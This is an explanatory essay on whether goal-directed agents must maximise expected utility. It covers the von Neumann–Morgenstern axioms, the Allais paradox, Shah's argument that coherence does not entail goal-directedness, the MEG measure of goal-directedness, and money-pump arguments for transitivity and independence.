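# Must goal-directed agents maximise a scalar utility function?

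## What does it mean to have a goal and to maximise a utility function?

Decision theory is the study of the reasoning behind an agent's choices, where the agent is usually a person but may also be an animal, an organisation or a machine. In its orthodox form, expected utility theory, an agent gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, and prefers the action with the highest utility on average. Philosophers mostly treat expected utility theory as a theory of how people should decide, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, while economists have often used it to describe how people do decide.

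A stronger claim is that any agent that pursues goals must behave this way, whatever its goals. Whether this is true depends on what counts as having a goal, what counts as maximising, and what kind of necessity "must" expresses.

### Goal-directed behaviour

A thermostat is the standard minimal example of a goal-directed system. It brings a room to 20°C whether the room starts at 5°C or 15°C, and if someone opens a window, it turns the heating up until the temperature recovers.

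*Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) reviews the philosopher Ernest Nagel's account, which identifies two marks of goal-directed systems, plasticity and persistence. Plasticity is the ability to reach the same end from many starting points and by different routes. Persistence is the ability to keep to that end despite disturbances, through internal adjustments that compensate for them. One of Nagel's examples was the water content of human blood, which the body holds at about 90%.

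A marble in a bowl fits the definition, though few people would say it has a goal. It comes to rest at the bottom from any point on the side and rolls back there after a nudge. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness*, Heylighen and Joslyn distinguish the two cases by effort. The marble returns to its equilibrium without doing any work, whereas a goal-directed system has to intervene to maintain a state that would not otherwise last, such as a warm room in winter.

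Okasha doubts that goal-directedness can be defined in terms of behaviour alone. A salmon may swim towards a home stream that has dried up, so the end that explains its behaviour need not exist. It is also hard to pick out one goal from everything a process brings about. Freshwater plankton move up and down during the day in response to light, but they probably benefit from something that goes along with light, such as avoiding predators. An observer at the lake cannot separate the two without an experiment, such as one using a lamp. Okasha prefers to look inside the system for a state that represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour. In a related test, psychologists train a rat to press a lever for food and then make the food unattractive to it. If the rat goes on pressing, they class the behaviour as habit.

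The behavioural definition is still the better starting point for asking whether agents with goals must maximise, because a definition that required a particular mechanism would settle in advance part of how those agents have to behave. The behavioural definition also allows for degrees of goal-directedness. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, imagines a thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater, so it chills the room further each time the temperature drops. An agent that kept succeeding after changes like this would need some model of what its actions do.

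A goal can be a single state, a range such as a body temperature between 35 and 40°C, or, as Heylighen proposes in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, an attractor, which is a state towards which a system moves from anywhere nearby. Most generally, Heylighen and Joslyn allow a goal to be a gradient on which some states are better than others. Such a gradient ranks states, and utility theory starts from a ranking.

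### Preferences and two kinds of utility

Decision theorists call the way an agent compares pairs of options its preference relation. They write A ≽ B when the agent likes A at least as much as B. If A ≽ B but not B ≽ A, the agent strictly prefers A, written A ≻ B. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, written A ∼ B. If neither holds, the agent has a preferential gap, so it neither prefers one of the options nor treats them as equal.

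People disagree about what a preference is. Many economists have read "prefers A to B" as "would choose A over B". Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a good reason for distinguishing preference from choice. Someone who takes an apple rather than a banana may wrongly believe the banana is made of wax, or may be indifferent and have picked at random.

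Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water. A scalar utility function gives each drink one real number, with higher numbers for the drinks the agent prefers. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 would work, and so would 100, 0 and −8. Utility that only ranks outcomes is called ordinal. For a finite set of options, an ordinal utility function exists exactly when the preference relation covers every pair of options and is transitive (defined below). In the early 20th century, Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalists" argued that utility could only be ordinal, since choosing tea over coffee shows which drink the agent prefers but not by how much.

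Ordinal utilities are not enough to predict an agent's choices when outcomes are uncertain. The same agent might have to choose between coffee for certain and a coin toss for tea or water. If tea, coffee and water have utilities of 3, 2 and 1, the coin toss has an average utility of 2, the same as coffee. If the utilities are 100, 0 and −8 instead, the coin toss averages 46 and coffee scores 0. Both sets of numbers fit the agent's ranking of the drinks, so we can't use the average to work out whether it prefers the coin toss or the coffee.

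To get a meaningful average we need cardinal utility, which also measures how strongly the agent prefers one outcome to another. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, found a way to obtain it from preferences, by including preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability attached to each. Its expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

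EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ)

Now suppose that the agent is indifferent between coffee for certain and a lottery with a 60% chance of tea and a 40% chance of water. We are free to fix two points on the scale, so let tea have utility 1 and water 0. If the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility, coffee must have the same utility as the lottery:

u(coffee) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

If the agent's utilities are 1 for tea, 0.6 for coffee and 0 for water, it will choose coffee over an even chance of tea or water, because that gamble has an expected utility of only 0.5. It will choose a gamble with a 70% chance of tea and a 30% chance of water over coffee, because the expected utility is then 0.7.

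Replacing u by 10u + 3 changes none of this. Tea now has utility 13, coffee 9 and water 3. The 60% lottery has expected utility 0.6 × 13 + 0.4 × 3 = 9, still equal to coffee. The even chance has 8, still below coffee, and the 70% lottery has 10, still above it. Because probabilities add up to 1, the expected value of 10u + 3 is always ten times the old expected utility plus 3, so the order of the options never changes. Squaring the original utilities keeps the order of the drinks but lowers coffee to 0.36 while the 60% lottery stays at 0.6, which contradicts the agent's indifference between them.

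Cardinal utility therefore works like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, where the zero and the unit are conventions. It makes no sense to call coffee 60% as good as tea, since on the new scale the ratio is 9 to 13. Ratios of differences stay the same, so the step from water to coffee is one and a half times the step from coffee to tea on both scales. We also can't compare the numbers between agents without further assumptions, because two people with identical preferences over drinks and lotteries may differ in how much they care which drink they get.

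### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The calculation for coffee assumed that the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out which preferences make that assumption true. In what follows, {pA, (1−p)C} is a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise, and A, B and C may themselves be lotteries. The four axioms are:

- Completeness. Of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them: A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
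- Transitivity. If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Independence. Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change the preference between them. For any C and any p above 0 and up to 1, A ≽ B exactly when {pA, (1−p)C} ≽ {pB, (1−p)C}.
- Continuity. If A ≽ B ≽ C, there is some probability p, from 0 to 1, at which {pA, (1−p)C} ∼ B.

The theorem is as follows. Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them, and assume that the agent treats a lottery over lotteries as equal to the simple lottery with the same overall chances. The agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to real numbers, such that

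L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M).

The utility function u is unique except for its zero and unit, so any other function whose expected value represents the same preferences equals au + b, where a > 0.

Completeness and transitivity put the options in a single order. Continuity excludes outcomes so bad that no probability of them, however small, is acceptable. Many people feel that they would not risk death for $10 at any odds, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, the same people will cross a road to pick up a $10 note.

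Independence carries the averaging, and it is the axiom that ordinary people most famously break. The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known case in the early 1950s. In one version, people choose between $2,400 for certain and a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain $2,400. They then choose between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, with nothing otherwise, and many of the same people go for the $2,500. No utility function over sums of money fits both choices. The first implies that

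0.34u($2,400) > 0.33u($2,500) + 0.01u($0),

and the second implies the reverse. So once lotteries are among the options, the claim that an agent maximises expected utility has real content, and some reasonable-looking people do not fit it.

### Representation and mechanism

The theorem doesn't require the agent to know its utility function or do any arithmetic. An agent can be represented as a maximiser if its choices are the ones that would maximise some utility function. An agent could make such choices by computing the utility of each option and picking the highest. A drinks machine could make the same choices from a stored list of which option to dispense in every possible comparison, without storing or computing any utilities.

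Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived utilities from choices or preferences. This is easy to forget because we usually reason in the other direction, from desires to choices. Abel and Ho (2026) conclude in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a utility of 4.3 has no meaning by itself, and that two utility functions mean the same thing when they represent the same preferences. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Okasha (2016) distinguishes a "mentalistic" reading, on which utilities are psychologically real, from a "behaviouristic" one, on which they only represent preferences. Okasha argues that the mentalistic reading is better for describing agents, but that we need the behaviouristic reading to say how agents ought to choose.

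It is risky to infer the mechanism from the behaviour. *Portia* spiders make long detours around obstacles to reach their prey by following a simple rule about whether there are horizontal lines in their field of vision, according to experiments described in Okasha's review of goal attributions. They look like planners because they lose sight of the prey on the way and seem to scan the ground before setting out.

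We cannot be sure of an agent's goal if we do not know what it believes. Levine describes a delivery drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map mislabels a motorway as the delivery address. A drone with a correct map and the goal of obstructing traffic could do the same. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem avoids this problem by taking the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences, but it requires the agent to have preferences over a very large set of possible acts, some of them nonsensical.

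Conversely, a program may calculate utilities and still not be representable as a maximiser, because it runs out of time or makes errors. Exact maximisation over long sequences of actions usually requires far too much computation.

### Decisions over time

Most goals take many steps to achieve. Reinforcement learning, in which engineers train agents with numerical scores, usually models such tasks as Markov decision processes. At each step, the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a). This probability depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. Each step also gives the agent a numerical reward, which it is meant to accumulate.

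A policy is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each situation. For a heating controller with the states "cold" and "warm", one policy is to switch the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. If the agent cannot see the full state, its policy may depend on everything it has observed and done so far.

The usual way to score a policy is by its expected discounted reward:

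E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

A utility function assigns a value to an outcome, which may be an entire history of states and actions, whereas a reward is assigned to a single step. Adding up discounted rewards gives one kind of utility function over histories. The reward that engineers use in training is also distinct from whatever the trained agent pursues. Levine notes that the two often differ, especially when the agent meets conditions unlike those of its training.

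### Three senses of "must"

The statement that goal-directed agents must maximise utility can be a claim of logic, of rationality or of fact.

Any agent whose preferences satisfy the four axioms can be represented as an expected utility maximiser. This has been proved, but the proof gives no reason to think that any particular agent satisfies the axioms.

If the claim is about rationality, it means that an agent that breaks an axiom is making a mistake. Each axiom needs its own argument, and some of these arguments are stronger than others. Many philosophers accept transitivity but deny that rationality requires completeness. They argue that rationality governs the judgements an agent has but does not require it to have a judgement about everything. A common argument for the axioms uses money pumps, which are series of trades that an agent's own preferences allow but that leave it with a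 sure loss.

As a claim of fact, "goal-directed agents must maximise a scalar utility function" means that some process turns agents into maximisers, or into something close to them. Levine suggests two such processes. The first is competition, which may eliminate agents with cyclical preferences because they will pay to trade their way round the cycle and end up poorer. The second is reinforcement learning, which trains agents against an explicit numerical objective. A third possibility is self-correction, where an agent notices that its preferences are making it worse off and revises them.

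Allais's problem shows why it matters which claim is being made. As a matter of logic, no utility function over sums of money fits the common pair of choices, but philosophers still dispute whether the people who make those choices are irrational. Many people do make them, so neither natural selection nor a lifetime of handling money has eliminated the pattern. Levine's argument from competition also holds only under certain conditions: someone must offer the trades, the losses must be large enough to matter, and the agents that lose must drop out or change.

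## Does all behaviour maximise some utility function?

No utility function over sums of money fits the common choices in Allais's problem. But a utility function can also be defined over whole histories of what the agent observes and does, and every deterministic policy maximises some utility function of that kind.

Any policy maximises the utility function that assigns 1 to every history in which the agent always does what the policy prescribes, and 0 to every other history. An agent that follows the policy gets utility 1 whatever the environment does, so its expected utility is 1, the maximum possible.

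Suppose a faulty controller switches the heating off whenever the room is cold. The room stays cold for three steps, and at each step the controller can choose "on" or "off", which makes eight possible histories. If we assign utility 1 to the history "off, off, off" and 0 to the other seven, the faulty controller maximises utility. We can construct a different utility function that a working controller maximises in the same way.

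Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) uses a slightly different version, which awards a point at every step where the agent takes the policy's action. This version can fail if the agent's choices affect how long it keeps running. If a policy has the agent switch itself off at the third step, an agent that obeys throughout earns three points, but one that disobeys at that step and then obeys for seven more earns nine. Giving utility 1 only for complete obedience avoids the problem.

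An agent that acts by tossing coins also maximises a utility function if we assign utility 1 to every history it might produce, though this function doesn't specify the odds of each history. An even simpler option is to assign the same utility to all histories, which makes every policy optimal.

### The twitching robot

Shah, an AI safety researcher, gives three examples of agents that maximise utility in this sense: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action starting with the letter "A", and an agent that works through a randomly generated list of actions. None of them seems to be trying to achieve anything. Shah concludes that being able to represent an agent as an expected utility maximiser does not show that it is goal-directed.

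Shah was responding to the argument that a very intelligent AI would avoid dominated strategies, so it would look to us like an expected utility maximiser, and so it would pursue goals in the way that people worry about. Shah accepts that such an agent would look like a maximiser, but the last step does not follow. People may well build goal-directed systems, but that is a prediction about people and their methods, which no theorem about preferences establishes. Shah does expect an agent that stores and maximises an explicit utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function has to be fairly simple to be stored.

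The twitching robot is different from a robot that has twitching as its goal. A robot that maximised its lifetime number of twitches would protect its power supply and collect spare motors. The twitching robot does nothing about a failing motor. It still counts as maximising a utility function, because when the motor gives out, we assign utility 1 to histories in which it gives out at that moment.

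None of this contradicts the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which starts from preferences between lotteries. If we only observe an agent's behaviour in a predictable world, we see it choose one history over the alternatives, but we never see it choose between lotteries. The axioms then require little more than a transitive ranking of histories, which we can always supply by putting the observed history at the top.

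### Utility over states and over histories

Consider an agent that will pay a penny to swap A for B, another to swap B for C, and another to swap C for A. If its utility depends only on which item it holds, the three swaps require

u(A) < u(B) < u(C) < u(A),

which no numbers satisfy. If utility can also depend on the agent's money, a function does exist, but it has to rank A with three pence less above A with the full amount. We can exclude that by assuming that the agent never prefers less money to more.

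If utility can depend on the history, a utility function can easily describe the agent's behaviour. The agent may enjoy swapping and value each swap at more than a penny. Someone who buys a ticket for a Ferris wheel also ends up where they started with less money, and most people would say they got what they paid for. The usual objection to cyclic preferences, that a trader can use them to drain the agent's money, assumes that the agent cares about what it ends up holding.

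The same move rescues the people in Allais's problem. Suppose that they value money in proportion to its amount, but that "getting nothing after turning down a certain $2,400" is a separate outcome, with utility r. Taking the certain $2,400 then maximises expected utility if

2,400 > 0.33 × 2,500 + 0.66 × 2,400 + 0.01r = 2,409 + 0.01r,

which holds when r is below −900. In the other choice there was no certain sum to turn down, so getting nothing has its ordinary utility of 0. The 33% chance of $2,500 wins by 825 to 816. Anyone who would find the disappointment as bad as losing more than $900 can therefore make both choices and still maximise expected utility.

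If we describe outcomes in enough detail, no two choices ever involve the same outcomes, so no pattern of choices can be inconsistent. Philosophers call this way of describing outcomes fine individuation.

Coarser outcomes do exclude some behaviour. Suppose three rooms, A, B and C, are arranged in a ring. At each step the agent can stay or move to the next room, and it always moves. Its utility is the discounted sum of rewards that depend only on the room, with γ = 0.9. If A gives a reward of 1 and the other rooms give nothing, an agent that starts in A gets 10 by staying there and about 3.7 by circling. Whenever the rooms give different rewards, the agent would do better to stop on reaching a room with the highest reward. Circling is optimal only if all three rooms give the same reward, in which case every policy is optimal.

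Restricting utility to states can exclude goals about how a result came about. A chess player may want to win without cheating, but the final position on the board can be the same whether or not the player cheated. We could add a record of past moves to the state, but if the record covers everything the agent has done, a utility function over states is as permissive as one over histories. Levine's 2026 survey uses the permissive version.

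### What a utility claim has to rule out

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher who reviewed Shah's essay, accepted the proof but thought Shah had misread the argument he was attacking. Kosoy took the argument to be that expected utility is the right mathematics for describing an agent that already has goals. The twitching robot is not a counterexample to this, since it has no goals.

But Kosoy also agreed that the conclusion is empty unless something limits the utility function, and mentioned that one possible limit is to consider only rewards that depend on the state of the environment. Kosoy thought the assumptions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem are not good enough for studying goal-directed behaviour. Kosoy thus conceded most of what Shah wanted. Richard Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, likewise found Shah broadly correct, but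 argued that the issue is more complex than Shah made it out to be.

Other critics reply that people who talk about utility maximisers have a much narrower set of outcomes in mind. For example, the claim that a bacterium maximises the sugar it absorbs over the next hour is false if the bacterium swims away from sugar it could easily have reached. The claim has content because we settled on sugar before looking at the behaviour and more sugar always counts as better.

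Shah holds that any such restriction is an extra assumption about the agent and needs its own argument. Natural selection is a reason to accept it for a bacterium, but the axioms give no reason to accept it for an arbitrary intelligent agent. Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, looks for an argument in the agent's actual preferences. These may be incoherent, and so under pressure to change, even when an observer can rationalise the agent's behaviour.

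One can also leave the outcomes unrestricted and ask whether the utility function helps explain the behaviour. Brangus (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, suggests that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour works by modelling it as an expected utility maximiser. A program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts the twitching robot perfectly, so modelling the whole world and searching for the action that maximises the robot's peculiar utility function would make the program longer but no more accurate. For a chess program, however, asking which move would win often helps predict its behaviour.

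Brangus also proposes a looser test, whether a particular observer can best predict the system by modelling it as a maximiser. Shah objected that many people without technical knowledge predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptop wants something, but they should not worry that it will take over the world. The shortest-program test does not depend on the observer's knowledge in this way, but it is hard to apply because no algorithm can find the shortest program in every case.

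These replies suggest that a utility claim has content if the agent could have done something that would have shown it to be wrong. We therefore have to choose the possible outcomes before we see the behaviour, and exclude functions that give every outcome the same utility. An even better test is whether the same function also predicts what the agent does in new situations.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

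*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure of predictive value called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when this helps us predict it. The paper defines an agent as goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict its decisions well by assuming it is optimising that function.

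In their example, a mouse is in the middle of a grid, with cheese to its left or right. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The utility function under test gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

To test the hypothesis, we need to know how a cheese-seeking mouse would behave. We could assume that it never makes a mistake, but then a single wrong turn would refute the hypothesis. MacDermott and colleagues instead allow for every level of competence. For each expected utility that the mouse could attain, they find the policy that attains it while being as random as possible. (Entropy is the measure of randomness.) Choosing the most random policy avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond how well it does. For this mouse, the policies all have the form

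P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

where β indicates how reliably the mouse pursues the cheese. At β = 0 it moves at random, and as β grows the probability approaches 1.

The value of β that best predicts the real mouse is ln 2, or about 0.69, which gives a probability of 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8.

The last step is to compare this prediction with blind guessing. The score for a prediction is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse actually did:

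0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

Guessing 50% each time scores ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The difference between the two scores, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG. MEG ranges from 0 for a mouse that moves at random to 0.69 for one that always goes to the cheese, which is the most that one choice between two options allows.

In general, for an agent with policy π and a utility function U,

MEG(π) = max over m of E[Σ (ln m(d | s) − ln(1/n))]

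Here m ranges over the maximally random policies for U, d is the decision the agent takes when it observes s, and n is the number of options it has. The sum covers all of the agent's decisions, and the average is over what happens when it follows π.

Replacing U by aU + b leaves MEG unchanged, as it should. MEG is 0 for any utility function that the agent's decisions cannot affect. It does not depend on whether those decisions raise or lower utility, so a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19.

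The construction that makes every policy optimal also affects MEG if U can depend on the agent's own actions. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that, with a flexible enough class of utility functions, every deterministic policy then has maximal goal-directedness with respect to its own actions. They avoid this problem by letting the user choose which variables U depends on, so the user can exclude the actions. If the twitching robot has no effect on the furniture, it scores 0 for every utility function over the furniture's position.

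When the utility function is unknown, the method searches a class of functions for the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions of the method on a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal beside a cliff. As they made the agent's moves more random, its measured goal-directedness fell towards 0 in both versions.

They then enlarged the goal from one square to three, and the score of the best policy for the known reward fell from 37.8 to 16.8. Scores add up over many moves, so they can be far above 0.69. More policies reach a larger goal by luck, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The score with an unknown utility function stayed at around 34, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked as though its goal were only those squares.

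A low MEG score may just mean that we tested the wrong outcomes. The score also depends on which situations the agent encounters, so two almost identical policies can score very differently if one early choice sends them to different parts of the environment. Computing MEG requires trying other policies in the same environment, which may be impractical for large systems.

### Measuring goals in 2026

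Researchers do not yet have an established way to attribute goals to artificial agents, according to Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. There are several rival measures. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare the probability of getting a policy by optimising for a randomly chosen reward function with the probability of getting it by choosing a policy at random. In small simulated environments, they found that a tendency to stay in the same state was the most useful sign of an unoptimised policy.

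Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. They point out that if there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse searching for cheese gets the same score as one that is wandering. This is not a serious problem for MEG, because MEG measures evidence of goal-directedness and a grid without cheese provides none.

Their point about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something yellow, and its behaviour in one grid is compatible with all three. We could swap the cheese for a yellow sponge, but there will always be further distinctions to test. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the measures describe how well a formal model fits a system, rather than a property of the system itself. Dennett's view already implies something like this. We can still use a measure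 of fit to show that one utility function predicts an agent better than another.

Behavioural measures also have trouble distinguishing an agent that lacks a goal from one that lacks the ability to reach it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares an agent's performance with what it could achieve by making full use of its abilities. An agent that is bad at measuring blocks will not build the tallest possible tower, but it can still get full marks for goal-directedness if it builds the tallest tower its abilities allow.

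Arghal and colleagues studied an agent's internal activity as well as its behaviour. They asked a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, to find its way to a goal square on a grid, and trained a classifier to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from that activity. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one, so many of the errors seem to come from a poor map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Other errors are harder to explain this way, such as the model picking up a key that opened nothing in 17% of the runs where the grid contained one.

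The reconstructed maps may not guide the model, since simple changes to its internal activity did not reliably change its moves. Researchers also cannot yet predict an agent's effective utility function from its training. Levine writes that a theory able to do this would be an important advance in AI safety.

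## Do agents that break the axioms of utility theory lose what they value?

Once we have settled what the outcomes are, an agent's preferences can break the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The most popular argument against breaking them is that it costs the agent something it values. The argument has two premises:

1. An agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility will, in some possible situation, follow a dominated strategy.
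2. Rational agents, or sufficiently capable ones, do not follow dominated strategies.

If both claims are true, rational or sufficiently capable agents can be represented as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if an available alternative is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. For someone who cares about money, paying £1 for a coffee they could have had for free is a dominated strategy.

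Philosophers usually put "rational" in the second premise, while writers on AI put "sufficiently capable". The difference matters because an agent might avoid every loss by a method that some philosophers consider irrational.

The first premise needs separate support for each axiom. Gustafsson (2022) makes the fullest attempt in *Money-Pump Arguments*, building money pumps against agents that violate completeness, transitivity or independence, and something close to one for continuity. Completeness is a special case, because an agent with incomplete preferences can block the pump by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. The arguments for the other axioms partly depend on completeness.

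### Transitivity

Preferences can form a cycle for ordinary reasons. Suppose someone can't taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with two, or between two lumps and three, and in each case prefers the cup with less sugar. They can taste the difference between one lump and three, and they prefer three. This person prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

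Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a penny to swap what it has for something it prefers. If it starts with A, a trader can offer it C for A, then B for C, then A for B. The agent ends up with A again, but 3p poorer.

An agent that knows about the offers in advance can do better. Suppose that declining an offer ends the trading. The agent can work backwards from the last offer, a method called backward induction. If it held B, it would pay to get A. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave it with A, which it likes less than C, so it would decline that offer and keep C. Accepting the first offer then means getting C for a penny, which it prefers to keeping A, so it accepts the first offer and declines the second.

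Wlodek Rabinowicz got round this in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) by having the trader repeat any offer the agent declines, up to three offers in all. Working backwards, the agent finds that declining the first offer would eventually leave it with B, while accepting would leave it with A at a small cost. It prefers A even at that cost, so it makes all three trades.

This pump has a weakness of its own. To work out what would follow from declining the first offer, the agent has to assume that it would choose rationally afterwards, even though declining would itself have been irrational. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid the problem with a different sequence of offers, which Gustafsson's book also uses. The agent starts with A, and accepting any offer ends the trading:

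1. Pay a penny to keep A.
2. Swap A for B.
3. Swap A for C.

The agent would accept the third offer, since it prefers C to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the agent would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A less a penny and B, so the agent pays the penny. It could have kept A for free by declining all three offers. The argument requires only that the agent trust itself to be rational at points it could reach without a mistake. Gustafsson also describes a longer sequence in which an agent pays over $1 million to keep A, if adding a penny to every option would not change its preferences.

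The philosopher Arif Ahmed suggested that an agent with cyclic preferences could regulate itself by refusing to start on any path that might lead to an outcome it would not choose from all the options. It would then decline to pay the penny. Gustafsson answers that the backward reasoning in favour of paying still applies, so the agent is irrational. Ahmed replies that the agent still keeps its penny. Gustafsson considers this irrelevant to whether cyclic preferences are rational, but it is directly relevant to whether the agent loses anything by having them.

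Transitivity also rules out more than cycles like this one. An agent violates it if it is indifferent between A and B and between B and C but prefers C to A. To show that this agent can be led into a loss, we have to assume that making one of the cups slightly worse would turn its indifference into a preference. An agent also violates transitivity if it likes A at least as much as B and B at least as much as C but has a preferential gap between A and C. Gustafsson excludes this last case only by assuming completeness.

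### Independence

Suppose an agent prefers X to Y, but prefers a coin toss between Y and Z to a coin toss between X and Z. It holds a ticket for the toss between X and Z, and pays $1 to exchange it for the other ticket. If the coin lands heads, it wins Y and pays another $1 to swap Y for X, so it has X and is $2 poorer. If the coin lands tails, it has Z and is $1 poorer. If it had kept the original ticket, it would have had X or Z without paying anything.

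An agent with foresight would refuse the first exchange, because it would know that it wasn't going to keep Y. Gustafsson's version therefore starts the agent with the ticket for Y or Z. The agent knows that if it wins Y, a trader will offer it X and it will accept, so its ticket is in effect a ticket for X or Z. It will pay $1 to have Y or Z without the later offer. It could have had the same thing for free by keeping its ticket and declining the swap.

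This pump does not apply to the people in Allais's problem, because their choices do not show whether they prefer X to Y when Z is not involved. Gustafsson builds another pump for them, using a version of the problem with larger prizes.

| Lottery | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| L2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| L3 | 0% | 11% | 89% |
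| L4 | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Many people prefer L1 to L2 and L4 to L3. Suppose such a person has a ticket that gives them L3 if a coin lands heads and L2 if it lands tails. After heads, they would pay $2 to swap L3 for L4. After tails, they would pay $2 to swap L2 for L1. They pay $2 either way, but before the toss their overall chances are the same with or without the swaps: 5% for $5 million and 50% for $1 million. Someone who sees this coming will pay $1 at the start to avoid the offers, although they could have kept the ticket and declined the swaps.

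The philosopher Lara Buchak defends the Allais preferences with a theory called risk-weighted expected utility. An agent may care about the overall spread of a lottery as well as the average, so it weights each possible improvement by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. For outcomes with utilities u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ u₃, the value of a lottery is

u₁ + r(probability of at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(probability of u₃) × (u₃ − u₂).

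If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent might have r(p) = p². Let nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. Then L1 is worth 1 and L2 is worth 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, so the agent prefers L1. L3 is worth 0.11² = 0.0121 and L4 is worth 2 × 0.1² = 0.02, so it also prefers L4 to L3. With the same utilities, an expected utility maximiser would prefer L2 to L1.

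Buchak's theory explains the preferences, but an agent with those preferences can still be money-pumped. Gustafsson's argument requires the agent to prefer a lottery to one that offers the same chances of slightly worse prizes, and Buchak accepts a stronger principle than this.

Another reply, which Gustafsson also finds in Buchak, is that an agent that pays at the start gives up nothing it could have had. It cannot make its later self decline the swaps, so keeping the ticket for free is not one of its options. Gustafsson grants that the payment may be sensible, but blames the preferences that make it necessary, because nothing else stops the agent from keeping the ticket for free.

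### Sticking to a plan

Edward McClennen replies that an agent can make a plan and stick to it, an approach called resolute choice. A resolute coffee drinker decides at the outset to decline all three offers, does so, and keeps A and all their money. A resolute person with Allais preferences keeps the ticket and ignores the swaps.

Gustafsson's money pumps rule this out by assuming that the rational choice at any point depends only on the options still open (decision-tree separability). Gustafsson distinguishes six forms of resolute choice and rejects all of them as answers to money-pump arguments. An agent that follows its plan while preferring to deviate acts against preferences that already include everything it cares about. If making the plan changes its preferences, it has given up the ones it was meant to defend. The agent might instead care about not being pumped for its own sake,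 but Gustafsson thinks this is irrational too, because a missed chance to keep something for free is a sunk cost.

Even if these objections are right, the resolute agent loses no money. Gustafsson says that the book defends money-pump arguments, not money pumps as effective ways to exploit people. On this view, an agent that changes its preferences to escape a pump has accepted the argument's point. The argument about capable agents is harder to defend, because an agent that can keep to a plan may break transitivity or independence without losing anything.

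Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, also question the argument that rationality requires the axioms. They think the policies that protect agents with incomplete preferences give us strong reason to doubt decision-tree separability. If we have to give up that principle, the argument no longer holds.

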